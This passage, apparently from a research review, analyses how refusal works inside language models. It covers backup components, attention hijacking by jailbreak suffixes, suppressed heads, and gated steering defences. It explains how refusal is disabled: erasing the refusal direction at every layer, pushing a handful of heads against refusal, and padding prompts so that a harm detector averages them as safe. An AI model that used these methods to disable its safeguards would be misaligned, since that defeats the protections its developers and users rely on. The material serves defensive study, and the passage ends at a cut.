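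Perhaps 30 percent of the recovery after a head was removed came from normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream before the model picks a word, rather than from another component taking over. Removing a head tends to shorten the vector in the stream. The model divides that vector by a number proportional to its length, so whatever remains in the stream has a larger effect on the output.

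### Backups and brakes

Self-repair can look the same from outside and work in quite different ways. Suppose component A adds 5 to a refusal signal whose total is 6. Removing A lowers the signal by only 3, because component B changes by +2. B could be a brake that A's signal was holding on, a backup that was already active, or a backup that was dormant. The invented numbers below show how far the signal falls in each case:

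| What B is | B's output before and after A's removal | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −2, then 0 | 3 | −2 | 3 | 2 |
| Active backup | 1, then 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Dormant backup | 0, then 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The interaction is 2 in every row, so it can't distinguish the cases, but the effect of removing B alone can. Removing B strengthens refusal if B is a brake, weakens it if B is an active backup and has no effect if B is a dormant backup. An attacker who has already removed A gains nothing by removing a brake, but has to remove either kind of backup to get the full effect.

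Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair is an existing opposition being released. They asked Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carry about half of the answer. Instead of deleting this signal, they turned it down in steps. A component that switches on after a loss should stay flat up to some point and then rise. The downstream components mostly followed a straight line instead:

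contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal no longer separates true from false, and −1 when the signal is fully reversed. Own and γ are constants for each component. Of 81 downstream components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of those 68, so they contributed more as the signal weakened.

This is good evidence against a hidden switch, at least on this task, but it does not rule out dormant backups. For example, a component with own = 2 and γ = −2 contributes 0 in the normal model and 2 once the signal is gone. It fits a straight line exactly but is still dormant by the table's definition.

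Components commonly oppose each other in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that layers in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, partly cancel the previous layer's output. When they subtracted a layer's output in Llama 3.1 8B before the next layer read it, the next layer sometimes wrote in the missing direction instead of opposing it.

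The best-studied backups, which supply "Mary" in the first section's example, were active before the removal. Gong, Lu and colleagues (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026) removed the three main heads in GPT-2 small, and the model's preference for the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads had raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this increase preserved the answer, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads again while holding the backups at their normal output. The preference fell by a further 0.57.

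Larger models may compensate less for removed components. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia models of different sizes on the same kind of name task, removing heads that together contributed 0.5 to the answer in each model. The 410-million-parameter model recovered the whole loss, while in the 12-billion-parameter model about 0.38 of the 0.5 loss remained. Most of the difference came from components that normally suppress the answer and do so less after the removal, which were strong in the small model but few in the large one.

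If refusal follows the same pattern, tests on small models will overstate how well large ones withstand the loss of a head. Frank found that single heads matter less to refusal in larger models, and the pattern would suggest that this is due to refusal being spread over more heads rather than better repair.

### Dormant features in refusal

The most direct evidence of backups in refusal comes from Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*. They worked with features from sparse autoencoders in Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-IT. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few features from a very long list:

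z = f(W_enc · h)

ĥ = W_dec · z

The list z holds the strength of every feature, and the function f sets nearly all of them to zero. Each feature has a fixed vector in W_dec, and the sum of these vectors, weighted by z, is ĥ, an approximation of h. To remove a feature, the researchers set its strength to zero, recompute the sum and add back the approximation error, h − ĥ, so that nothing else in the activation changes. Removing a feature whose strength is already zero should therefore have no effect.

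The search for features that sustain refusal had three stages:

1. Prakash and colleagues computed a refusal direction by the difference-in-means method and picked the features in each layer whose vectors pointed most nearly along it.
2. They pruned this set, keeping features that noticeably affected the probability of the word "I", which opens many refusals.
3. They looked for related features with a factorization machine, a classifier that takes account of pairs of features as well as single ones.

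The classifier in the third stage predicts whether a prompt is harmful from the feature strengths x:

ŷ = w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ (over i < j) (vᵢ · vⱼ)xᵢxⱼ

The first sum treats each feature separately. When two features are active together, the second adds an amount that depends on their learned vectors vᵢ and vⱼ. Prakash and colleagues added the features whose vectors most resembled those from stage 2.

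Across 861 harmful prompts, stage 2 left 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Many of them turned out to be inactive on the very prompts for which the search had selected them: 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma. By the reasoning above, the researchers should have been able to drop these from the removal without losing anything. The attack success rates were very different:

| Features removed | Gemma-2-2B-IT | Llama-3.1-8B-IT |
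|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 8% |
| Stage 2 features | 33% | 70% |
| Stage 2 features, except the inactive ones | 12% | 43% |
| Stage 2 and stage 3 features | 31% | 57% |

A classifier judged whether the replies contained harmful content, so the results reflect more than missing apologies. The researchers conclude that removing the active features lets the silent ones turn on and keep the model refusing. When they tested this by removing only the active features, 74 percent of the silent features in Llama turned on.

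However, about 97 percent of the features that turned on in Llama after the removal did so at the marker that opens the text, before the user's request. Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so for a given set of removed features, the activation at that marker is the same for every request. The features that turned on there therefore cannot have detected harm in the request. They could still affect refusal, because later heads can read from the marker, but they may equally be a general disturbance caused by the removal.

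Prakash and colleagues therefore artificially raised the activations of the same features on harmless requests. Gemma responded to a request about meditation with a refusal that called it illegal. This connects the features with refusal, though some of Gemma's other replies made little sense. Llama produced broken sentences that repeated "no", which is much weaker evidence of a connection.

In the control experiment, removing equal numbers of random features produced no harmful replies in Llama and 5 in Gemma, but those features were all active. A fairer comparison for the silent features would test whether adding random silent features to the removal also raises the success rate.

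Removing the stage 2 features may also affect more than refusal. It raised Llama's prediction error (cross-entropy loss) on general text from 2.46 to 3.35, while removing the single refusal direction left it at 2.46. The features also depend on the autoencoder used to find them, unlike heads, which are fixed parts of the model. Prakash and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained from different random starting points shared only about 30 percent of their features. Another autoencoder might therefore divide the same signal differently and give a different count of backups.

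Some features depend on one another rather than acting as backups. Removing only the stage 3 features from Llama switched off 12 percent of the active stage 2 features and weakened the others by 81 percent on average. In Gemma, the same test switched off 3 percent and did not weaken the rest. A refusal circuit can evidently contain both chains of dependent features and backups, and an ablation that breaks a chain may activate a backup elsewhere.

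### Removing refusal layer by layer

If one layer can do another's work, refusal should survive when an attacker disables only some of them. An informal 2026 experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tested part of this idea. The experimenter computed a separate refusal direction for each of the model's 32 layers, using 297 harmful and 297 harmless prompts. Layer 12's direction had the strongest effect. The experimenter then compared three removals on 100 other harmful requests:

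| Direction removed | Attack success rate | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's direction, at every layer | 97% | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction | 97% | −0.98 |
| Each layer's own direction, except at layer 12 | 98% | −0.96 |

A lower refusal score means the model is less likely to refuse. The success rates come from checking replies against a list of phrases. The few replies counted as refusals actually complied but contained words such as "cannot" or "illegal".

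The last row shows that an attacker doesn't need to remove the direction at layer 12. The experimenter concluded that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary, but the result doesn't show that other layers compensate for layer 12. Whatever that layer writes passes to layer 13, where the next removal can erase it. Redundancy could be tested by removing the direction from a few layers and checking whether the others rebuild it.

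*Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*, a project that Tan calls largely a negative result, came closer to that test. Tan set the strength of the refusal direction to zero at one layer of Gemma 2B and tracked it through later layers. The direction came back, and it recovered more fully when it was removed at an earlier layer. After removal at layer 5, it returned almost to its normal strength.

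Tan interprets this as self-repair, but there is a simpler explanation. In the undamaged model, the MLPs in layers 6 to 12 already write much of the refusal direction. A cut at layer 5 erases only what earlier layers have written, so the direction would return even if the later layers' outputs did not change. Comparing each later layer's output with and without the cut would distinguish the two explanations. The main dataset also had only three pairs of requests, and a group of heads that controlled refusal on those requests did not control it on more varied ones.

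The explanation makes little difference to an attacker. Erasing the direction at one early layer may fail because later layers write it again, but erasing it at every layer prevents this.

### Why a null result can mislead

When a component has a backup, ablating that component alone understates its importance, as with the OR gate in the first section. A dormant backup is even harder to detect, because it has no effect until the component it backs up is removed. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the undamaged model, so no score built from those measurements can tell them apart.

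When removing a component barely changes refusal, the result is hard to interpret. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports that removing any one of the 40 attention layers of Phi-3-medium, except the first, left refusal nearly intact on 16 requests. The removed layer might play no part in refusal, another layer might compensate for it, or the model might have had more refusal signal than it needed. In Frank's head-group tests, altering one head did almost nothing, while altering ten ended most refusals. Either of the last two explanations could account for that result.

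Joint removal would expose the backups, but the number of tests grows steeply with the size of the group. For the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, it is

pairs: 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776

triples: 1,024 × 1,023 × 1,022 / 6 = 178,433,024

At one second per test, testing the pairs would take about six days and testing the triples more than five and a half years. If one head in a circuit had three backups, the tests would have to remove heads in groups of four.

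Gong and colleagues offer a shortcut for researchers who already know part of the circuit. They remove the known heads, S, and score every other head u by how much its importance grows:

score(u) = (effect of removing u when S is gone) − (effect of removing u when S is present)

Each candidate head needs two tests, so checking all the remaining heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 2,000 tests. In GPT-2 small, the score ranked a known backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that measured only the intact model. For refusal, S could be a set of safety heads that a single-head search has already found. The method would still miss the backups of any safety head left out of S.

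### When backups protect a model

Backup components make refusal harder to disable if they fail independently. Suppose an attack disables each of n components independently with probability p, and the model still refuses if any component survives. The attack then succeeds with probability pⁿ, which is about 3 percent for five components and p = 0.5.

Now suppose that the components also share a weak point, and that the attack hits it with probability c. The probability of success becomes

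c + (1 − c)pⁿ

With c = 0.3, the same five components fail together about 32 percent of the time, and adding more components cannot bring this below 30 percent. A white-box attacker who can find and erase the weak point raises c to nearly 1, so the number of backups has little effect on the failure rate.

Backup components for refusal appear to share a weakness, because erasing the refusal direction also removes the contribution of any backup that writes along it. The features in Prakash and colleagues' first two stages probably have this weakness, since the search chose them for pointing along the refusal direction. They may protect against an attacker who removes features one by one, but much less against one who removes the direction.

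If the main heads and their backups all depend on the same harm signal, an attacker who suppresses that signal deprives both of their input. Chu and colleagues' results suggest that refusal heads depend only partly on the detection heads in most of the models they tested. A backup may also not activate if an attack corrupts a head without removing it, a possibility discussed in the next section.

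The better evidence for protective redundancy comes from refusals that don't use the usual direction, such as Llama 2's refusals under its system prompt and those that use the nearly independent directions Wollschläger and colleagues found. Even those directions looked more like parts whose effects add up than full backups. Developers may have to train fuller backups into a model, which a later section discusses.

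## What does a successful attack change inside the model?

A successful jailbreak usually weakens the refusal signal at the end of the prompt, largely by changing what certain attention heads write into the residual stream. Other heads often keep responding to harm, so a model can comply while its activations still encode the request as harmful. Different attacks affect different heads, and researchers have not settled how much the attacks have in common.

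### How a suffix draws attention away from the request

Arditi and colleagues examined one adversarial suffix in Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran the model on 128 harmful instructions that it normally refuses, with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, the refusal direction was strong both with no suffix and with the random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level seen with harmless instructions.

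The eight heads that write most strongly along the refusal direction normally attend to the instruction, where the harmful words are. With the adversarial suffix, they attended to the suffix and wrote much less along the refusal direction. This happens because a head's attention shares add up to 1, so more attention to the suffix leaves less for the rest of the prompt.

A result from one suffix in one small model is weak evidence. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied 1,200 suffixes in Gemma-2-2B. In 1,000 successful attacks, they stopped different parts of the text from attending to the suffix. Nearly every attack failed when they did this to the last few chat-template tokens, the markers between the request and the reply. Attacks failed only occasionally when they did it to the reply itself.

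The suffix does more than make the model open with a word like "Sure" and then carry on. When the researchers started the reply with agreeing words themselves and blocked the same attention again, more than 60 percent of the attacks still failed for most suffixes. They also ran the test in reverse, on 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks on the same request. Copying the attention output at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed.

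Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much each piece of text contributes at the last template token. Let Y be the total attention output there:

dominance = (contribution of the text · Y) / |Y|²

Suppose the suffix contributes (4, 1) and the request contributes (0, 1), so Y is (4, 2) and |Y|² is 20. The suffix's dominance is (4 × 4 + 1 × 2) / 20 = 0.9 and the request's is 0.1. In the real model, adversarial suffixes had over 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, including handwritten jailbreaks. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to be more dominant, with a correlation of 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest.

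If dominance drives the attack, reducing it should restore refusal. Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the top 1 percent of contributions from the user's text to the template tokens, ranked by attention share. The attack success rate fell from 60 to 9 percent in Gemma-2-2B, to 16 percent in Qwen2.5-1.5B and to 24 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, and general knowledge scores fell by at most 1 point. The test used existing suffixes, none of them designed to get around the change. Dominance also measures only the size of the suffix's contribution, not whether it opposes refusal.

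### Tracing the refusal signal back to heads

In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin and colleagues (a different team from the one behind *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*) asked which heads lose their refusal signal under attack and which keep it. They took the refusal direction r from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B and layer 14 of Llama-2-7B. To find out how earlier heads contribute to it, they used a basic property of matrices. If a matrix W turns an input x into Wx, then

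(Wx) · r = x · (Wᵀr)

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. The vector Wᵀr is the direction in the input that becomes r in the output. For example, let W turn (a, b) into (b, 2a), and let r be (0.6, 0.8). The input (3, 5) becomes (5, 6), which has a strength along r of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8. Here Wᵀr is (1.6, 0.6), and the input's strength along it is also 1.6 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.8.

A head's OV matrix is fixed, so the researchers could trace r back through the heads one layer at a time. For each head, this gave the direction in its output that feeds the later refusal signal. A head's score on a prompt is the strength of its output along that direction at the end of the instruction.

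The tracing is approximate because it leaves out the MLPs and normalisation. As published, it also counts only paths that pass through a head in every layer, although an early head's output can reach the middle layers directly through the residual stream. The scores are therefore more useful for choosing which heads to test than for measuring their influence exactly.

### Suppressed and persistent heads

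Yin and colleagues scored every head up to the layer of r on three kinds of prompt: harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and attacked versions of those requests that succeeded. They compared the scores on two kinds of prompt by how much their distributions overlap:

overlap = ∫ min(p₁(x), p₂(x)) dx

The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The researchers kept heads with an overlap below 0.5 between harmful and harmless requests, since these respond to harm. They then compared harmful requests with their attacked versions and sorted the heads into three groups:

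- **Stable heads** have an overlap above 0.5, so the attack changes them little.
- **Suppressed heads** have an overlap below 0.5 and score lower under attack. Yin and colleagues call them adversarially compromised heads.
- **Strengthened heads** have an overlap below 0.5 and score higher under attack. The paper's name for them is safety-aligned heads.

Stable and strengthened heads both keep signalling harm during a successful attack, so both are persistent. The counts were similar in the two models:

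| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads examined | 416 | 480 |
| Stable | 80 | 43 |
| Suppressed | 21 | 20 |
| Strengthened | 17 | 19 |

More than 60 percent of the suppressed heads are in layers 0 to 3, while the strengthened heads are mostly in layers 5 to 12. But the groups have no sharp boundary. In Llama-3-8B, lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.4 gives 7 suppressed heads, and raising it to 0.6 gives 45.

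The sample is also small. Yin and colleagues started with about 10,000 attacked prompts and kept only those where the model refused the plain request and complied with the attacked version. This left 176 pairs for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B. The filter removes failed attacks, so the sorting cannot show whether suppression distinguishes successful attacks from failed ones.

### Pushing eight heads against refusal

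To test whether the suppressed heads matter, the researchers imitated the attack's effect on plain harmful requests. They pushed the output of chosen heads against each head's own refusal direction and measured how often the model complied:

| Heads pushed | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0% | about 0% |
| 8 suppressed heads | 95.0% | 81.6% |
| All suppressed heads (21 and 20) | 99.5% | 83.7% |
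| Random heads (21 and 20) | 4.0% | 10.2% |

The random control has as many heads as the full groups, so even about 20 random heads had far less effect than eight suppressed ones. Suppressing these heads is therefore enough to stop most refusals in both models. Yin and colleagues do not claim that real attacks work only this way.

The compliance rates may overstate how much harmful help the models gave. In one published example, the prompt was a request for ways to evade a screening tool, but the altered Llama-3-8B gave instructions for using the tool. The other published replies are mostly coherent, but the researchers did not test the altered models' general abilities.

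Making Llama-3-70B comply required pushing more heads. Pushing eight suppressed heads raised compliance only from about 6 to 7 percent, but pushing 20 raised it to 76 percent and pushing 40 raised it to 97 percent. This fits Frank's finding that single heads matter less in larger models. The evidence is preliminary, since only 40 pairs passed the filter and the test used 50 requests.

### Where the suppression comes from

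A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so its score splits exactly into a part from the original request and a part from the text the attack added. Yin and colleagues measured both parts in standard deviations of the head's score on harmless prompts.

The median contribution from the words of the request was within 0.15 of zero for both suppressed and strengthened heads. The attack text, by contrast, contributed about −1.5 to the typical suppressed head and about +1.5 to the typical strengthened head. In Llama-3-70B, the figures were about −4 and +2.

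Yin and colleagues conclude that attacks silence some heads without erasing the model's representation of harm. However, the extra activity in the strengthened heads comes from the attack's text rather than the harmful request, so some of these heads may be responding to text that looks like a jailbreak instead of to harm. Wrapping harmless requests in the same text would help distinguish the two explanations, because heads that detect jailbreaks would still respond and heads that detect harmful requests would not.

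The researchers also measured how much of the middle-layer signal survives. They averaged the absolute strength of the heads' activations on plain harmful requests, on attacked requests, and on attacked requests with the strengthened heads pushed against refusal:

| Model | Plain request | Attacked | Attacked, strengthened heads pushed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.397 | 0.222 | 0.181 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0086 | 0.0062 | 0.0053 |
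| Llama-3-70B | 0.0045 | 0.0040 | 0.0034 |

The attacks removed 44 percent of the signal in Llama-2-7B, 28 percent in Llama-3-8B and 11 percent in Llama-3-70B. Pushing the strengthened heads removed 14 to 18 percent of what was left, so most of the surviving signal must come from other sources, such as the stable heads. The measure counts a head that writes strongly against refusal as much as one that writes strongly for it, so the averages may overstate how much of the surviving activity supports refusal.

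### A detector built on the surviving signal

If a signal of harm survives a successful attack, a detector should be able to read it. Yin and colleagues built one that needs no training of the model and only one pass over the prompt. It works in four steps:

1. Measure how strongly each component writes along the refusal direction at the end of the instruction.
2. Express each value in standard deviations from that component's average on harmless prompts.
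3. Keep the components that best separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and average the highest values among them.
4. Flag the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold.

They tested it on ten sets of prompts, three of them made up of attacks. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed harmful prompts and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. The second column treats the model's own refusals as the detector:

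| Model | Model's own refusals | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.470 | 0.853 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.506 | 0.860 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.664 | 0.752 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.797 | 0.888 |

WildGuard, a separate model trained to spot harmful content, scored 0.880. The gain was largest on attacks that the model failed to refuse. On one attack set, Gemma-2B's own refusals scored 0.270 and the detector scored 0.976. The gain for Llama-2-7B on the same set was much smaller, from 0.581 to 0.649.

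The detector works well in most of the models, which supports the claim that information about harm remains in many places after an attack has stopped the model from refusing. The result provides little evidence about the strengthened heads in particular, because the detector uses any component that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and in Llama-3-8B it averages 875 of them.

False alarms are a serious weakness of the detector on harmless requests that look harmful. In Llama-3-8B, it correctly passed only 41.8 percent of one set of these requests, though the model itself accepted even fewer, 32.9 percent. Yin and colleagues did not test the detector against an adaptive attack. An attacker who can read the activations could try to suppress the surviving signal along with the refusal.

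### Removing a head and corrupting it

The intervention that Yin and colleagues call ablation pushes a head against refusal, which does more than remove the head. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal is above 1.5. One head contributes 1 to the signal and the other components contribute 2. Removing the head lowers the total from 3 to 2, so the model still refuses. Pushing the head's contribution from 1 to −1 lowers the total to 1, so the model complies.

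Self-repair could widen this gap. A corrupted head still writes to the residual stream, so a backup that activates only when the head writes nothing might not activate. Backups may not work this way, though, since Ahmad and colleagues found gradual compensation.

Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, found that zeroing up to 20 heads chosen for their attention to the system prompt barely changed refusal in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, while misdirecting attention ended many refusals. This is consistent with the eight-head result, because Yin and colleagues chose heads by their link to the refusal direction and shifted the heads' outputs instead of zeroing them. A head can attend closely to the system prompt and still contribute little to refusal, especially if other heads attend to the same instructions.

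Zeroing heads can end refusal when researchers choose the heads differently. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ranked heads by how much they write along the refusal direction. They then zeroed the top heads while four Llama and Qwen models processed 50 harmful requests. Zeroing a moderate number sharply increased the share of replies that a content classifier labeled harmful. With 50 of its 1,024 heads zeroed, Llama-3-8B gave detailed answers to requests it had previously refused.

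That ranking uses the size of a head's contribution and ignores its sign, so it can select heads that oppose refusal as well as heads that support it. Zeroing many heads also damages the model. With 200 heads zeroed, Qwen-7B answered 46 percent of the requests by apologising and saying it did not know what the user meant. A phrase list would count those replies as refusals.

These studies differ in both the heads they target and the type of intervention, so their results can't show how much each matters. A direct test would compare zeroing a set of heads in one model with separately pushing the same heads against refusal.

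### Whether attacks share a target

Some jailbreaks add unreadable strings, some set up a role-play and some disguise the request as code. If these different attacks all weaken the same internal signal, one defence could protect it against all of them.

Several studies suggest that different attacks act on the same feature inside the model. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) measures the average shift that each of four attacks causes in the residual stream and compares it with the reverse of the refusal direction. It argues that the attacks share a general mechanism, effectively removing the refusal direction.

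Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested whether different types of jailbreak work through a shared mechanism, using Qwen1.5-14B, MPT-7B and two Vicuna models. For each type, they computed a vector by subtracting the average activation on plain requests from the average on jailbroken versions. Most of the vectors had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. They then subtracted each vector from the model's activations while it processed previously successful jailbreaks of many types. On average, at most 14 percent of the jailbreaks still worked, and for most vectors under 5 percent did. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 57 to 71 percent working.

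This shows that one correction can block many attacks, but those attacks may still work in different ways. Every vector comes from contrasting prompts that the model tends to accept with prompts that it tends to refuse, so subtracting any of them may just add refusal back. That would also block a jailbreak that worked in some other way. Comparisons of activation shifts have a similar problem, because any attack that makes a model comply is likely to lower a signal that predicts refusal, whatever the attack did first.

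Ball and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks succeed by making requests seem less harmful to the model. Successful jailbreaks usually lowered the harmfulness signal, but the size of the drop was not clearly related to how often a jailbreak worked. *JailbreakLens* (2024) also reports that varied attacks make harmful prompts look safe to classifiers trained on a model's activations, though attacks differ in how well this effect persists through about the last ten layers. Yin and colleagues' detector could still identify many attacks, so whether harm recognition seems to survive depends partly on which components researchers measure and how.

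Other evidence points to differences between attacks. *HARC* tracks the harmfulness and refusal signals separately while the model reads the prompt, and finds a different pattern for each of three attacks:

| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play (DAN) | Intact | Suppressed |
| Rewording by another model (PAIR) | Reversed | Active |
| Request disguised as code (CodeAttack) | Suppressed | Suppressed |

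PAIR can succeed while the refusal signal is active, which is hard to reconcile with a single shared mechanism. A defence that checked only for a weak refusal signal would miss such attacks.

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) tested whether successful jailbreaks share features across attack methods, using 10,800 attempts from 35 methods. The researchers trained classifiers to predict from the activations at the last prompt token whether an attempt would succeed. Accuracy on attack methods in the training data was above 80 percent in two Llama models and Ministral-8B, and at least 70 percent in Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers left one method out of the training data and tested on it, average accuracy was mostly below 70 percent, and many classifiers did worse than guessing. Ministral-8B was the exception, with consistently higher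 accuracy.

Another, simpler explanation for the poor transfer could be that the classifiers learned to recognise the attack method. Some methods succeeded far more often than others, so recognising the method could produce a good score but would not help with a new one. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that shared features may exist that their classifiers did not find. The features they did find still affect behaviour. When they used a small neural network to shift activations away from predicted success, average compliance with 100 plain harmful requests fell from 21.0 to 4.8 percent. Using a linear classifier instead lowered it only to 15.2 percent.

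Attacks could also weaken the same overall signal through different heads. In Llama-2-7B, Huang and colleagues found that every attack lowered the total contribution of the eight highest-scoring heads, but which heads weakened depended on the attack. One family of attacks almost completely bypassed a head in layer 12 while increasing the contribution of another in layer 16. Protecting only the heads that one attack suppresses may therefore leave the model open to other attacks, which is one reason to train models to spread refusal over more heads.

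## Why can a defence that waits for a harm signal fail?

A conditional defence acts only when its detector recognises an attack, so if the detector misses, the attacker faces the undefended model. Researchers have made one detector miss every attack in a test. A model's own refusal can fail in a similar way when an early component does not respond to the request. Newer defences check for signs of harm in places that are harder for an attack to change.

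### Steering behind a gate

A conditional defence that works by steering can take this form:

h′ = h + g(x)αv

Here h is an activation, v is a vector that promotes refusal, and α sets its strength. The gate, g(x), is 1 if the harm score of prompt x passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. An always-on defence uses the same formula with g fixed at 1.

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method of this kind, known as CAST. It computes v from replies that open with a refusal and replies that open by complying. It computes a second vector, c, from harmful and harmless prompts. The harm score is the cosine between the activation and its projection onto c, which is the part of the activation that lies along c:

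score = cos(h, projection of h onto c)

If h is (3, 4) and c is (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and the score is 9 / (5 × 3) = 0.6. An activation of (1, 4) would score only about 0.24. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first activation would open the gate. In some layers harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones, so Lee and colleagues used a search to choose the layer, the threshold and whether the gate opens above or below it. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the gate opens when the score at layer 7 is below 0.048.

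They tested the method on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table gives refusal rates without and with CAST:

| Model | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

These were plain harmful prompts, not jailbreaks, so the results do not show how well the gate works when an attacker tries to stop it from opening.

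The small change on harmless prompts is the main attraction of a gate. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, measured what happens without one. They steered three models towards refusal, either on every prompt or only when a detector fired, and counted refusals of harmless prompts that sound harmful:

| Model | With a gate | Always on |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 12% | 86% |
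| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 87% |
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 69% |

The gate added no over-refusal in any of the three models. It also did not weaken protection, because the detector fired on every attack in this test. Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model, which carries information between tokens in a running state instead of using attention. On this model, the defence cut the success rate of one family of jailbreaks from 98 to 5 percent both with and without the gate.

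The comparison makes the gate look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers had trained the detector to pass harmless prompts of this kind. On a harder set from another source, the detector wrongly fired on 21 percent of the harmless prompts, and the gated model refused 46.3 percent of the harmless prompts. A detector can also learn the wrong cue. One trained on plain prompts fired on 78 percent of harmless requests wrapped in a jailbreak template, so it was partly detecting the template. Adding such examples to the training data reduced that rate to zero, and the detector still caught every harmful prompt.

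### What a closed gate costs

When g(x) is 0, h′ equals h, and the defence has no effect at all. Let u be the attack success rate without the defence, d the rate with the defence switched on, and m the share of attacks that the gate misses. If the misses have nothing to do with which attacks would succeed, then

attack success rate = m·u + (1 − m)·d

Redarc Labs' funding proposal on Manifund gives figures that fit this formula. The lab tested its defence, which acts on refusal heads and compliance heads, against a jailbreak that uses gradients to choose its text. The attack succeeded 66 percent of the time on the undefended model, 33 percent with the defence always on, and 42 percent with a conditional version. Therefore

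0.66m + 0.33(1 − m) = 0.42

which gives m = 0.09 / 0.33, or about 27 percent. If an attacker could raise m to 1, the success rate would return to 66 percent. Lowering the gate's threshold would reduce m, but the gate would then open on more harmless prompts too.

The estimate of 27 percent depends heavily on the assumption about misses. Out of 100 attacks, 66 succeed without the defence and 33 still succeed with it on. If the defence never helps an attack, it stops 33. The conditional version let 42 succeed, so its gate must have missed 9 of those 33. The other 67 attacks end the same way whether or not the gate opens, so it could have missed any number of them. The true value of m could therefore be anywhere from 9 to 76 percent.

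It is also unclear whether the always-on version is better. The proposal does not state how many attacks the lab ran or which model produced these rates. With 100 prompts in each arm, the 95 percent interval for the 9-point gap would run from about −4 to +22 points. Using the same prompts in both arms could narrow it.

The lab lists an adaptive attack as future work. It also plans to go back to a conditional defence, triggered by a classifier that uses the compliance heads. That classifier has an AUC of 0.943, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is encouraging for ordinary prompts, but an adaptive attacker would search for the cases the classifier gets wrong.

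### Attacks on the detector

Someone who runs their own copy of the model can delete a gate like this, along with everything behind it. The gate helps only when the attacker has to use the developer's copy, though they may have studied the same weights elsewhere. Bosco and Srinivasan assume such an attacker, who knows the defence and controls the prompt but cannot change the weights or the detector.

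On Falcon-Mamba, their detector gave every token a harm score and averaged the scores over the prompt. It fired on every plain harmful prompt, and the attack success rate was 6.7 percent. The researchers then added text chosen to lower the average. The detector fired on none of the altered prompts, which raised m in the formula from 0 to 1, and the success rate rose to 95 percent, the same as with no defence.

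The fault was in the averaging, because the request's own tokens still had high scores. Suppose two tokens score 8 and four added ones score −6. The average is −1.3, which looks harmless. Bosco and Srinivasan replaced it with a weighted average that favours high scores:

score = Σ wₜsₜ, where wₜ = exp(τsₜ) / Σⱼ exp(τsⱼ)

With τ = 1, the four low-scoring tokens get almost no weight, and the result stays very close to 8. Text at the end of a prompt cannot change the activations at earlier tokens, so it cannot lower the request's scores. When the researchers tuned new text against the repaired detector, it still fired on every prompt. They did not test an attacker who rewords the request.

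An attack can weaken a gate without aiming at it. In Mistral-7B, the researchers tuned adversarial suffixes while the steering was switched on for every prompt, so the attack was designed to overcome the steering and not the detector. These are the success rates on 100 requests, according to a judge that considers the whole reply:

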